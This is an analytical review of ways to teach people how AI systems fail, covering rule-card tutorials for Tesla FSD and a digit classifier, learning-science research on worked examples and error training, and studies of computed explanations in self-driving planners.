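Linja wrote four rule cards from this material, two about lanes and two about timidness. She weighed danger and general usefulness as well as frequency, so unexpected stopping, the second most common theme, has no card of its own.

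One of the lane cards covers residential roads without painted lines. On such a road, FSD will most likely drive in the middle, partly in the oncoming lane. According to the card, this may be because the car treats the two kerbs as the edges of its lane and centres itself between them. If another vehicle approaches, the driver must take over and move to the right, or the other vehicle will have to get out of the way.

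The if-then statement, the reason and the examples are much like those on the zero card, but the probability differs. To measure it, Linja would have needed a Tesla and many roads with and without lines, in different towns, states and traffic. She judged this impossible and used traffic-light colours instead. Green stands for problems that are less likely and less dangerous, red for the most likely and most dangerous, and yellow for those in between, including the unmarked road.

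This is reasonable when nobody has better figures, and drivers will understand it at once, but the colours combine frequency and danger, which a driver needs to know separately. It is hard to say which colour to give a swerve that happens once in 10,000 miles but could be fatal. A driver also can't calculate anything from a yellow light. The colours have no equivalent of the 69 per cent for zeros, and nobody can check whether the rule beats a simple guess such as "it will stay in its lane". A card with one mark for frequency and another for danger would at least keep the two separate.

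Linja made the practice and test questions from videos, mostly ones FSD drivers had posted on YouTube. She cut them into clips of about 15 to 25 seconds, hid anything that could identify the driver, and added boxes or short notes where the important detail was easy to miss. Each clip freezes at some point, and learners predict what will happen next. In one clip, the Tesla is in the middle of an unmarked road when another car turns onto it and comes towards the camera. Learners choose from possible answers during practice and type their own in the test.

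The boxes and notes make the clips easier to follow, but drivers don't have them on the road, where part of their job is to notice that the lines have disappeared. Pointing this out in every clip gives learners less practice in noticing it themselves, so an author might remove the hints as they improve.

### Exploring the system and asking its users

The two lessons show what each source of content is good for. Someone exploring a system on the Discovery Platform can count successes as well as failures to find out how often a pattern holds. They can also check an idea as soon as it occurs to them. But they will find only the failures that are in the collection and that they think to look for.

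User reports come from real conditions and may describe problems the author would never have imagined. Drivers also describe the signs that came before an event, how dangerous it was and why they think it happened, all of which can go on a rule card. But the reports can't show how often a problem occurs. The 71 statements about lanes make up 26 per cent of the collection, but that doesn't mean FSD chose the wrong lane on 26 per cent of drives, because nobody counted the drives on which it kept to its lane, and few people post about those.

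The reports may also give the wrong order, because a frightening event is more likely to lead to a post than a dull one, and some drivers post far more than others. Linja calls the drivers impartial because they have no obligations to Tesla. That is a good reason to trust them more than an advertisement, but they were also volunteers testing unfinished software. She cites research showing that drivers of such cars tend to be experienced, confident with computers and interested in automation, so different things may surprise them than would surprise someone who has just bought a first Tesla.

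Their explanations need checking too. A driver can see that the car moved to the middle of the road, but can only guess that it mistook the kerbs for lane markings, so Linja labels this a possible reason. If the guess is wrong, the rule may still predict well on roads like those in the reports but fail on one with lines and no kerbs.

Besides using public forums, an author could take raw material from Collaborative XAI, the question-and-answer site of Mamun and colleagues. A question that many people ask suggests a topic for a rule card, and an answer with a good example may provide part of the card's text. An organisation that runs such a site can also ask users for details that a social media post would leave out, such as how often they have done the same thing without trouble.

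An author can combine the two sources by taking ideas from user reports and testing them on the system. For the meal app, several complaints about green cubes would suggest a rule. The author could then photograph 100 salads with apple and 100 with avocado and count the app's mistakes, as Linja did with her zeros. Software can also select the cases for a lesson, but it needs data in which somebody has already marked the right answers.

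### Who pays and who publishes

Linja had no access to the developers, the program code or a car, but she finished the FSD lesson within the six weeks she allows a newcomer. Even at 40 hours a week, she would have worked less than 240 hours. For comparison, Gupta and MacLellan (2021) say in *Designing Teachable Systems for Intelligent Tutor Authoring* that intelligent tutoring software usually takes 200 to 300 hours of developer time for each hour of instruction.

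The totals look similar even though the products are very different. A tutoring program has to respond to what each student does, which takes a lot of programming, while a cognitive tutorial's rule card is one page and its practice questions can run on ordinary survey software. Most of the effort in a cognitive tutorial goes into finding out what to teach, and adding another practice question after that takes little work.

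The six weeks also produced only four rules, for a system with at least sixteen kinds of reported problem. Linja could start from a collection of driver reports, and thousands of owners had already filmed or described what the car does. Someone writing a tutorial for a hospital's internal diagnostic tool would have no such material and might have to watch doctors use the tool for months. The tutorial may also need changes when the software changes, although Linja expects revising a rule to take little effort.

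Developers could do the work most easily, since they have the test results, the error reports and often the true rates that Linja couldn't measure. But she points out that publishing a product's failures and limits is not in the developer's interest. Her interviews with 13 participants after the FSD lesson suggest that it could put off some buyers, though the group was tiny and nobody was actually buying a car. Five said the training had made them less likely to buy such a car, four said more likely, and four said it made no difference. Those who had become less likely to buy mostly mentioned the bugs and errors they had seen.

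It matters who publishes the lesson, because newcomers turn first to Tesla, which has the best data on the failures but the least reason to publicize them. When Linja asked participants in the same interviews where they would look for training, they mentioned material from Tesla 30 times and existing Tesla drivers only 10 times.

Users publish failures, often for free, but rarely count them or turn them into lessons. Independent trainers can sell such lessons, and at least one company already offers training for FSD drivers. According to Linja, though, the existing courses seem to draw on individuals' limited experience, without systematic testing. An employer that must pay for its staff's mistakes perhaps has the strongest reason to commission a tutorial. A hospital or an airline can also require the developer to hand over error data as a condition of purchase, which an individual car owner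 cannot do.

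## What learning research says about worked cases, exploration and errors

Cognitive tutorials teach through worked cases, practice, exploration and examples of failure. Education researchers and psychologists have studied all four for decades, mostly with people learning mathematics, science or ordinary software. Their results can test the assumptions about learning in Klein and Mueller's proposal.

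Learning researchers usually report results as effect sizes, written *d* or *g*. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average learner in the higher-scoring group did better than about 69 per cent of the other group.

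### Worked examples

A worked example is a problem shown with its complete solution. A student might see how 3x + 4 = 19 becomes 3x = 15 and then x = 5, before solving a similar equation alone. Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* describes a typical experiment, in which one group alternates between studying worked examples and solving problems while the other only solves problems. Both groups then take a test.

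In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined the results of 55 such experiments, according to the University of Delaware. The experiments compared worked examples with more standard methods such as solving practice problems. The education blog Learning and the Brain gives the average effect as 0.48 in favour of worked examples, though not every study favoured them.

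The usual explanation is cognitive load. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, and it has room for only a few things. Someone who has never solved an equation must try out possible steps while remembering the goal and what they have already tried, which leaves little room for noticing why a step works. A written solution shows them the steps, so they can focus on why each one works.

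A new user of the meal app would face a similar search if asked to work out why the app labelled a salad fatty. The cause could be any ingredient, the dressing, the bowl or the lighting, and the user would have to keep track of them all from one photograph to the next. A tutorial can show the apple salad next to the avocado salad and explain the error.

People who already know a subject need less of this help, and it can hold them back. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues covered 60 studies of it with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* suggests that motivation may be part of the reason, because support makes a novice feel more competent but may make an expert feel less independent.

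### The dispute over discovery

In 2006 Kirschner, Sweller and Clark criticised teaching that leaves learners to discover things with minimal guidance. Their main objection was that exploring something complex puts a heavy load on working memory, as Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues recount in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011). Defenders of discovery replied that they had never wanted all learning to be unaided, so the two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of teaching.

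Alfieri and colleagues tried to settle the question with two meta-analyses covering 164 studies. The first compared unguided discovery with explicit teaching. The second compared guided discovery, where learners got help such as regular feedback, with other kinds of instruction. In the table, a positive number means the discovery group learned more.

| What the discovery group did | What the other group had | Effect size |
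|---|---|---|
| Worked without guidance | Any explicit teaching | −0.38 |
| Worked without guidance | Direct teaching | −0.29 |
| Worked without guidance | Feedback | −0.46 |
| Worked without guidance | Worked examples | −0.63 |
| Explored with guidance or regular feedback | Other instruction | 0.50 |
| Explained the material or task | Other instruction | 0.36 |
| Came up with rules, strategies or answers | Other instruction | −0.15 |
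| Any of the three kinds of assisted discovery | Worked examples | 0.06 (not significant) |

Mathematical Musings' blog post *Yes, actually* interprets the paper as answering yes to the question in its title, but notes that others cite it in favour of explicit instruction. The results support giving learners some help, but they don't show that assisted discovery is better than a good worked example.

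The −0.38 disadvantage of unguided discovery may be an overestimate, because the effect was −0.67 in leading journals, −0.24 in lower-ranked ones and practically zero in unpublished work. However, Alfieri and colleagues calculate that it would take more than 3,500 unpublished studies to make the overall result statistically insignificant. The disadvantage was also smaller for adults (−0.26) than for adolescents (−0.53), which matters because most users of AI advice at work are adults.

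Klein and Mueller believe that people learn by explaining a system to themselves, and the effect of 0.36 supports asking them to do so. A tutorial author could show learners the misjudged salad and ask why the app got it wrong. Asking learners to come up with the rules without that support looks less promising.

Exploration can also fail because people don't know how to explore. Alfieri and colleagues describe the psychologist David Klahr's work on teaching children to change one thing at a time in an experiment. If children change several things at once, nothing in the materials shows them the mistake, so Klahr recommends teaching the method first and then letting them practise. A user who replaces the avocado, moves the plate and turns on a lamp will have the same trouble with the meal app. A short lesson on changing one ingredient at a time might make later exploration much more productive.

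### Learning from errors

Error management training encourages people to make mistakes. Trainees get some basic information about a new program, then attempt difficult tasks on their own. The trainer doesn't help when something goes wrong, but repeats statements such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"

Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The comparison groups either followed step-by-step instructions or explored without the encouragement. On average, error management training had an advantage of 0.44, but this depended heavily on the test:

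- During training, it had no significant advantage.
- On tests after training, the effect was 0.56.
- On tasks similar to those in the training, it was 0.20.
- On tasks that needed a new solution, it was 0.80.

The encouragement itself seems to matter, since the method still had an advantage of 0.19 over exploration without encouragement. Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues (2003) tested this directly in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process* by teaching 87 people a computer program in three ways. According to Keith and Frese, exploration with encouragement led to better results than either exploration alone or step-by-step training.

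The lack of an advantage during training suggests that practice scores can mislead tutorial authors about how well a lesson works. Keith and Frese cite a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three movements. People who practised the movements in random order did worse during practice than those who practised one movement at a time, but better afterwards. Similarly, people who answer ten questions about apple and then ten about dressing might score well in practice but show poor judgement a week later.

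People with so little guidance probably did so well partly because ordinary software shows its users what they have done. If someone tries to insert a table and a picture appears, they know at once that they chose the wrong command. Alfieri and colleagues found that unguided learners did worse in mathematics, science, problem solving, and verbal and social skills, but computer skills were not among the areas they listed.

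Some tasks give much less feedback. A person searching a database gets a list of records but may not know whether they are the right ones. In one experiment of this kind, by Debowski, Wood and Bandura, step-by-step training beat error management training by about 0.75. In another, by Gully and colleagues, people learning a decision-making task did better by about 0.50 when told to avoid errors. Across all the studies, error management training had a significant advantage only where feedback was clear, although the difference between clear and unclear feedback fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

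The database experiment also shows how loosely researchers use the labels. Alfieri and colleagues list it among their studies of assisted discovery, with an effect of 1.07 in favour of the discovery group. The same guided lesson seems to have counted as step-by-step training in one meta-analysis and as discovery in the other.

Research on error management training supports only part of a cognitive tutorial, because in that training learners make the errors themselves. When a tutorial shows the meal app mistaking apple for avocado, the learner only watches the app's error. The learner makes an error when they predict "no" and the app outputs "yes". The evidence is therefore better for having learners predict the app's answers than for showing them its mistakes.

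A study of firefighters comes closer to such a gallery. Joung and colleagues (2006) gave one group stories in which the officer in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, and gave another group only success stories. Keith and Frese report that the group given stories with mistakes identified more problems in new scenarios. They left this study out of their average because the trainees hadn't made the errors themselves.

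Researchers have only recently synthesized the evidence on learning from other people's errors. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) covers 42 papers and 177 effect sizes, comparing erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. This is the right comparison for a tutorial author deciding whether to show failures or successes, but students can usually work out why a wrong solution is wrong, whereas they may find no such reason in a photograph that fooled a neural network.

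### Rules and exemplars

A tutorial author must also decide whether to state the pattern or show only the cases. Psychologists have two accounts of how people form categories. In one, people store individual cases, called exemplars, and judge a new case by its similarity to them. In the other, they apply an if-then rule, such as "if it has feathers and a beak, it is a bird".

Similarity can mislead, as in Linja's example of a whale, which looks and swims like a fish but is a mammal. The learner also has to know which similarities matter. Someone who sees three misjudged salads, all in blue bowls, may decide that the app has trouble with blue bowls, whereas a rule directs attention to the green cubes.

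Rules, however, require somebody to put the pattern into words. An experienced user may sense that the app will get a photograph wrong without being able to say why. A rule card can't convey that sense, but exemplars might. Linja also cites work by Forbus and colleagues, who argue that analogies with earlier cases are more flexible than rules, while rules can be more precise and consistent.

Linja's solution is to teach the rule first and attach cases to it, so that learners later remember each case as an application of the rule or as an exception. The argument is plausible, but her review of the psychology gives no effect sizes comparing rules with exemplars. The worked-example research fits her argument fairly well, since a worked example also shows a general method applied to a single case. An experiment by Gick and Holyoak (1983) fits it too, since people who compared two analogous stories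 were more likely to apply what they had learned to a new situation.

### An office display

Most of this research is about lessons, but *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) followed people who used a machine learning system at work for six weeks without a lesson. The system estimated whether a manager was free to be interrupted, and a screen outside the manager's office showed the estimate as a colour between red and green.

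Four managers in a university's human resources department had trained the system for three months by answering hourly questions about whether they minded interruptions. It learned to match their answers from signals such as talking in the office and keyboard and mouse activity. Tullio and colleagues interviewed eight of the managers' staff, once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about what the system sensed and how it turned this into a colour. Half of the staff also saw the features that contributed most to the current estimate, up to three at a time, which is a simple kind of computed explanation.

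Over the six weeks, the staff dropped some of their wrong ideas about what the system could sense. They named about two correct signals at both the beginning and the end, but fewer wrong ones at the end. Their reasoning was sometimes faulty. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change on the screen, and wrongly concluded that the system didn't use sound.

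Their ideas about how the system worked changed much less. Tullio and colleagues found four kinds of mental model:

- Two people thought it followed a list of simple rules, such as turning red if the manager was on the phone.
- Two thought it recognised the manager's activity and looked up how important that activity was.
- Three thought it compared current activity with past averages, which was closest to the truth.
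- One thought the manager set the colour by hand.

The last person saw the list of features every day but thought it was the manager's justification for the colour. When the screen was red even though the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had forgotten to press the key. Someone with this mental model sees every system failure as a human lapse, so more failures won't correct the model.

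The list of features made no significant difference to either kind of belief. People who learned of a signal from the screen one week had nearly always forgotten it by the next, except for sound. Tullio and colleagues suspect that the features were too low-level, because they didn't show how the signals combined or how they related to the training phase. A tutorial could explain both, but the study didn't test one.

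With only four people in each group, the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit. The staff also had little reason to study the screens. People reported relying on the display in only 9 of the 43 short surveys they filled in at the doors. Someone whose job depended on the system might learn more in six weeks.

The staff did discover one boundary condition without help. The system couldn't sense whether the manager was in the room, so it sometimes showed an empty office as open to interruption. Participants often complained about this in interviews. This failure is easy to learn because anyone who walks in sees that the screen was wrong.

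### Teaching people about an unreliable system

Users of AI systems rarely get feedback as clear as an empty chair. When the meal app shows "yes" and the user skips the salad, nobody measures the fat to check the answer. Without the correct answers, a user who tried the app on a hundred lunches would learn what it usually answers but not when it is wrong. AI advice is therefore more like the database search than like inserting a table, which favours guided cases that come with the correct answer.

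Chance makes exploration harder still. Someone learning a word processor can press a key once and know what it does, but a statistical system may depart from its usual pattern at any time. Linja's rule about zeros held for 78 per cent of open ones and 60 per cent of closed ones, so a learner who tried one of each would have only a 47 per cent chance (0.78 × 0.60) of seeing both follow it. Linja used 100 of each kind, but few users would have the patience for that. The office worker who ruled out sound after one conversation may have been misled by chance.

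Rare failures are also easy to miss. If the app makes a certain mistake on one plate in 100, about 37 per cent of people who try 100 plates won't see it. An author who has collected such mistakes can show one in a minute. When the system is a car, this is also safer than letting people discover the mistake themselves.

Exploration works better for people who already know the system, can check its answers and will meet problems the author didn't foresee. The effect of 0.80 on new kinds of task is the best evidence for this, but it comes from only some of Keith and Frese's 24 studies, nearly all of which taught software or database searching. Trainees in such studies had to find a new way to make a program do what they wanted. None of these meta-analyses measured whether people can notice a wrong answer when nothing on the screen flags it, which users of AI advice have to do.

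Worked examples don't carry over perfectly either. The algebra student's method works on every equation of the same type, but a user who has learned that the app gets green cubes wrong will sometimes see it get them right. The user may then decide that the rule is false, or may trust the rule too much and reject good advice. Practice questions should include cases that break the rule, about as often as the system breaks it.

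The research suggests an order for the lesson. A new user of the meal app could start with pairs of solved cases and a stated rule, then predict the app's answers to a mixed set of plates and explain its mistakes. After that, the user could photograph meals cooked from recipes with known fat content, changing one ingredient at a time. An experienced user could start with the recipes.

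## Experiments on predicting what the system will do

The research on worked examples, exploration and errors mostly involved school subjects or ordinary software, but Mueller's group at Michigan Technological University has tested its ideas on people learning about AI systems. Linja ran five experiments, four with handwritten digits and one with videos of a Tesla. Other members of the group tested lessons and explanations drawn from users' posts. Nearly all of this work is about whether people can predict or understand a system, which is the first step in the argument for tutorials.

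### Four experiments with digits

In the digit experiments, students saw an image of a digit, such as a zero, and predicted whether the classifier had labelled it 0 or 6. Most people can read a zero, so Linja told students to give the label they expected from the classifier even if they recognised the digit.

About 50 psychology students, averaging about 20 years old, took part online for course credit. Each student worked through four pairs of digits, with a different kind of training for each pair. Linja rotated the combinations so that no kind of training always went with the easiest pair. After training on each pair, students saw 32 test images, for a total of 128. Linja could therefore compare each student's results across all four kinds of training, which makes good use of a sample this size.

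The table shows the average share of correct predictions. Someone guessing at random would get 50 per cent.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 58 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| No training | – | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Successes only | 51% | – | – | – |
| Failures only | 56% | – | – | – |
| Successes and failures, in separate blocks | 55% | – | – | – |
| Successes and failures, mixed | 56% | 69% | 81% | – |
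| Rule card only | – | – | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | – | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Full tutorial (rule card and practice) | – | 73% | 92% | 91% |

In study 1 the students only looked at cases, 40 images with the classifier's labels for each pair, and they learned very little from them. Failures helped more than successes by five percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. This fits Klein and Mueller's preference for showing failures, but students who saw both kinds did no better than those who saw only failures. The study also had no untrained condition, so the students may have learned almost nothing from the cases.

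The test's design probably lowered scores. It included errors in both directions, such as zeros read as 6 and sixes read as 0, and Linja had chosen the images without looking for patterns. Students could also answer "I don't know", which earned no points, whereas a guess would have been right half the time.

For study 2 she removed that option, reworded the instructions and kept only one direction of error for each pair. She also replaced images that didn't fit the examples or the new rules. Students with no training then scored 65 per cent, more than any trained group in study 1. An untrained person can do fairly well on this version by judging whether a particular zero looks like a 6.

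### How the test changed the result

In study 2, the full tutorial gave students an advantage of 8 percentage points over no training. Study 3 used the same kinds of training but left out images repeated from the lesson and digits that fitted more than one rule, and the advantage was 19 points.

Removing the repeats should have hurt trained students, who could no longer answer from memory. The larger advantage therefore probably came from removing the ambiguous images, though the wording of the instructions also changed slightly and the students were different. Removing those images was a reasonable way to test whether students had learned the rules, but the 8-point advantage in study 2 may be closer to what a tutorial would achieve at work, where ambiguous cases remain.

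The scores in studies 3 and 4 are also suspiciously high for these rules. According to the rule card for open and closed zeros, a user who follows the rule perfectly can be right at most 78 per cent of the time, but students who took the full tutorial averaged 91 or 92 per cent across the four pairs. The more likely explanation is that the test consisted mainly of digits on which the classifier had followed the rules, because Linja had been replacing the ones that didn't fit. Alternatively, the other rules may be much more accurate than this one.

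The 92 per cent therefore shows that students learned what the tutorial taught, but not how well they would predict the classifier on digits nobody had selected.

### Rules or practice

Linja concludes that rules work better than examples alone. In study 3, students scored 92 per cent after the full tutorial and 81 per cent after seeing examples of successes and failures. The rule cards used the same cases as the examples condition, so better examples can't explain the difference.

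However, the full tutorial also made students answer questions and gave them feedback, while students in the examples condition only looked at examples. Research on error management training suggests that making predictions would help by itself. The rule card had another small advantage, since students had to keep it on screen for at least a minute.

The practice-only condition doesn't separate the effect of rules from the effect of practice either. When students answered a practice question, they received feedback on which rule applied and why, so they learned the rules without seeing a rule card.

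In study 4, students who had only the rule card scored 11 points above the untrained condition. In study 3, students who saw only examples scored 8 points above it. Neither group had practice, so stating the rule may have added about three points to what students got from the examples, though this comparison is rough because the two groups came from different experiments.

The evidence for combining the card with practice is also mixed. The full tutorial beat practice alone by 5 points in study 3, but in study 4 the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant. In study 2 both conditions scored 73 per cent, and Linja remarked at the time that the card didn't seem to matter. She also reports that all the conditions in study 2 differed significantly from one another, which is hard to reconcile with identical scores. The full tutorial did significantly better than the card alone in study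 4.

This suggests that tutorial writers should spend the time on practice questions and explain the rule in the feedback. The card might still be useful to consult later, as Linja suggests, but she tested students immediately after the lesson, so her results don't show whether it helps people remember days or weeks later.

A useful next experiment would add a condition in which students answer practice questions and are told only whether each answer is right or wrong. If they did as well as students given the full tutorial, tutorial writers could skip the work of finding and stating rules. If they did much worse, the case for explicit rules would be far stronger.

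### Predicting a Tesla

The fifth experiment used the lesson on Tesla's FSD. The 47 participants were again students, and all had a driving licence. Half learned the two rules about lanes, and half learned the two rules about timidness. For example, FSD is timid at a stop sign, where it waits for every other vehicle to leave the junction, including those that arrived after it.

Each student studied two rule cards and answered eight practice questions. The test had 12 video clips, three for each of the four rules. Students typed what they thought the car would do next, which is harder to get right by guessing than a choice between 0 and 6. Two people marked the answers separately and agreed on 92 per cent of them, then settled the rest by discussion.

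Students scored 30 per cent higher on the rules they had learned than on the rules they hadn't. Each half of the students learned the rules the other half didn't, so the difference can't be due to either the lane clips or the timidness clips being easier. The experiment is good evidence that a short lesson, written without access to the car or its software, can teach people to expect particular behaviour.

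It is weaker evidence for Linja's larger claim that rules give learners a general understanding they can apply to new situations. The study compared trained and untrained rules in the same people and had no group without training. If learning about lanes had also helped students predict how FSD behaves at stop signs, their scores on the untrained rules would have gone up, and the difference between trained and untrained rules would have shrunk. We would expect a large difference if most of the learning was limited to the rules taught.

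The lesson may also have made students worse at the untrained rules. Someone who has just learned that FSD drives in the middle of the road might look for this in every clip and miss that the car is hesitating. Linja could have checked for both effects by adding a third group that took the test without any lesson. The digit experiments have the same problem, since a student with no training on one pair of digits could have learned something from training on the other pairs.

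### Trust after the lesson

Linja also measured trust before the training, after it and after the test, using a questionnaire with 19 statements. Average trust fell from 3.07 to 2.87 and then to 2.70, a drop of 12 per cent overall. She describes the scale as having five points, but her results table gives a range of 1 to 6, so it is unclear how these averages compare with its midpoint.

The questionnaire covers several attitudes, and they didn't all change in the same way:

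| | Before training | After training | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and competence | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.55 |
| Understanding and predictability | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.99 |
| Familiarity | 2.77 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| Trust in the automation | 3.19 | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Intentions of the developers | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| General willingness to trust automation | 2.77 | 2.59 | 2.47 |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The students seem to have lowered their opinion of the car more than their opinion of Tesla or of automation in general.

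Linja gives two reasons for the fall in trust. The lesson showed the car's failures, and the test then surprised students with situations the lesson hadn't covered. The scores for understanding fit the second reason, since they rose after the lesson and fell after the test. But the test also showed students more clips of the car misbehaving, which could have lowered their trust even if none of the questions had surprised them.

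A lower trust score can be good or bad, depending on the driver. A driver who trusted FSD enough to look at a phone would be safer trusting it less, while one who already grabbed the wheel at every junction might only become more nervous. Linja suggests that training may need to restore trust afterwards, but this makes sense only if people end up trusting the car less than its performance warrants. She didn't measure what level of trust would have been right.

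The students who learned most did not lose the most trust. Trust fell by 10 per cent among those with above-average test scores and by 14 per cent among the others, and she found no statistically significant link between trust and test scores.

### Learning from other users

In two laboratory experiments reported in *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla*, Mamun and Mueller (2023) gave people information from forums where drivers discuss Full Self-Driving (FSD), then tested whether they could detect and predict hazards in simulated driving. The trained participants were better at both.

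Recognising hazards is closer to what a driver needs than naming the car's next move, because a driver who recognises one early has time to take over. However, a driver who saw danger everywhere would also recognise every hazard. For training to improve reliance, drivers must also learn to stay calm when the car is doing well.

Mamun and Mueller argue that forums may offer some of the best training because the manufacturer doesn't control them. They conclude that such explanations may improve the safety and acceptance of these systems. The result on hazards supports the claim about safety, but the claim about acceptance is doubtful because a lesson made from the same kind of material lowered trust in Linja's experiment.

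The group also tested the idea behind its question-and-answer site for users in two experiments, reported in *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* (Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2022). People who had access to other users' explanations understood the system better and were more satisfied with it than people who didn't.

Unlike an up-front tutorial, a site like this lets users look something up when a problem arises. Mamun and colleagues suggest that it may offer support that the dominant approaches to XAI don't. But evidence that users' explanations are better than none doesn't show that they are better than a heat map. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of usefulness, as trust was in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment.

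### No computed explanation and no decision

None of Linja's five experiments included a computed explanation, although she presents her method as an alternative to other ways of explaining AI. The closest was the condition in which students saw examples, which she treats as similar to local explanations. A page of labelled digits doesn't highlight any part of an image, whereas a heat map might have drawn students' attention to the gap in an open zero. Computed explanations have also improved people's predictions of what a driving system will do, so a gain in prediction alone doesn't show that tutorials are better than computed explanations.

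Her participants also never had to decide whether to rely on the system. In the Tesla test, she asked them to write what would happen next, not what they would do as the driver. A student could correctly predict that the car would stay in the middle of the road and still react too late, or take over much earlier than necessary.

With digits, predicting the classifier's output seems closer to deciding whether to rely on it. A student who looks at a zero and predicts "6" is predicting an error, and should reject that output. But users don't need a tutorial to do this, because they can see the mistake when the image is plainly a zero. A tutorial matters more when users can't easily check the answer, as with the meal app, but that is also when it is hardest to turn a correct prediction into a correct decision.

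A modest change to the digit test would bring it closer to such a case. Students could see digits too blurred to read with confidence, along with the classifier's label, and decide on a final answer. One group would get the tutorial, another heat maps, and a third only the label. Comparing the groups' answers when the classifier was right and when it was wrong would show whether the tutorial helped students judge when to rely on the classifier.

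### How often an open zero is really a mistake

In Linja's tests, half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so nobody could score well by always predicting that the classifier would be correct. In normal use, that strategy would be right 89.2 per cent of the time.

Suppose a student who has taken the tutorial correctly predicts 92 per cent of the classifier's errors and 92 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 ordinary digits, of which the classifier gets 108 wrong, the student would predict about 99 of the errors but also expect an error on about 71 digits that the classifier gets right. About four in ten of the outputs the student doubted would therefore be correct, and the student's overall accuracy would be less than three percentage points higher than that of the lazy strategy. Someone who scored 73 per cent, like the untrained students in study 3, would do much worse than that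 strategy.

These figures still assume that ordinary digits fit the rules as closely as the test images did. The rule about open zeros shows what can happen when they don't. According to its card, the classifier misread 78 of 100 open zeros and correctly read 60 of 100 closed ones. Linja calls such figures the true base rate, meaning how often the pattern occurs, but this is hard to reconcile with the classifier's overall accuracy.

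The collection she took the zeros from may have contained too many errors. According to Linja, 5,000 of the platform's 10,000 cases were correctly classified, which hints at this.

It is possible to estimate the true rate under three assumptions:

- The collection contained more errors than normal use would.
- The misread zeros she counted were typical of misread zeros, and the correctly read ones were typical of correctly read zeros.
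- The classifier misreads zeros at its overall error rate of 10.8 per cent.

Her 200 zeros include 118 errors, taking every closed zero not read as 0 to be a 6. Of these, 78 were open, or about 66 per cent. Of the 82 correctly read zeros, 22 were open, or about 27 per cent. Applying these shares to 1,000 ordinary zeros gives:

| | Open zeros | Closed zeros | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread as 6 | 71 | 37 | 108 |
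| Read correctly | 239 | 653 | 892 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |
| Share misread | 23% | 5% | 11% |

As a formula, the share of open zeros that the classifier misreads is:

(0.108 × 0.66) ÷ (0.108 × 0.66 + 0.892 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23

The rate on the card was 78 per cent. The lower figure depends on the collection the zeros came from, and its calculation assumes that 59 per cent of the zeros in that collection were errors, as in the 200 that were counted. The result would be 30 per cent if exactly half the zeros in the collection were errors, and would remain at 78 per cent if the collection had no excess of errors.

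At 23 or 30 per cent, a user who took the card literally would do badly. With the figures in the table, a user who couldn't read the digits and reversed the classifier's answer for every open zero would correct 71 errors but spoil 239 correct answers, lowering accuracy from 89 to 72 per cent. Predictions would be less accurate too. A student who applied the rule perfectly, predicting "6" for every open zero and "0" for every closed one, would be right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for a student who had never heard of the rule and always expected the classifier to be right.

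The rule is still useful. An open zero is more than four times as likely to be misread as a closed one, so a user with limited time should check the open ones first. By checking 31 per cent of the zeros, they would find 66 per cent of the errors.

After checking an open zero, users gain by replacing the classifier's answer with their own only if they are right on more than 77 per cent of such zeros, which is how often the classifier is right on them. Most people can manage this when the digit is legible. A user judging the fat content of a salad from a photograph may be less accurate than the app, and would then do better to accept its answer even on the plates the tutorial has taught them to doubt.

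## Experiments on explanations computed by the system

Linja compared her lessons with no lesson or with weaker ones. To judge whether a tutorial is worth the effort, a developer also needs to know how much software-generated explanations help people. Some of the most favourable evidence for such explanations comes from research on self-driving cars.

### Concepts on the dashboard

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put a computed explanation on the screen of a real car. The team came mainly from MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company. *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

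The explanation comes from a change to the car's motion planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path. The original planner generates several candidate paths from a description of the scene. It scores each path on how closely it resembles human driving, using a measure learned from 80 hours of expert driving, and picks the path with the highest score.

Kenny and colleagues replaced the scoring step with two new ones, which they call a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. The first rates the situation on concepts that people understand, such as "Close to cyclist" or "Approaching stopped vehicle". The second calculates the path's score from those ratings alone. If *z* is the network's internal encoding of the scene and one path, the change is:

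- original planner: score = *R*(*z*)
- planner with CW-Net: score = *R′*(*C*(*z*))

Here *C* produces the concept ratings, and *R* and *R′* are the old and new scoring layers. Because *R′* receives only the ratings, the ratings on the screen determined the choice of path. Many other explanation methods only reconstruct a reason afterwards, and may get it wrong. The new layers learned to copy the original planner's choices, and in simulation the two versions' driving performance differed by less than 1 per cent on every measure.

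The ratings can still be wrong about the road. On scenes held back from training, CW-Net found about three quarters of the scenes that belonged to a concept (an average recall of 77 per cent), but most of its detections were false alarms (a precision of 23 per cent). A driver can use the screen to see what the planner is reacting to, but not to find out what is ahead.

### Three surprises on a test track

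Kenny and colleagues tried the system on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver ready to take over. They describe three situations where the explanations helped.

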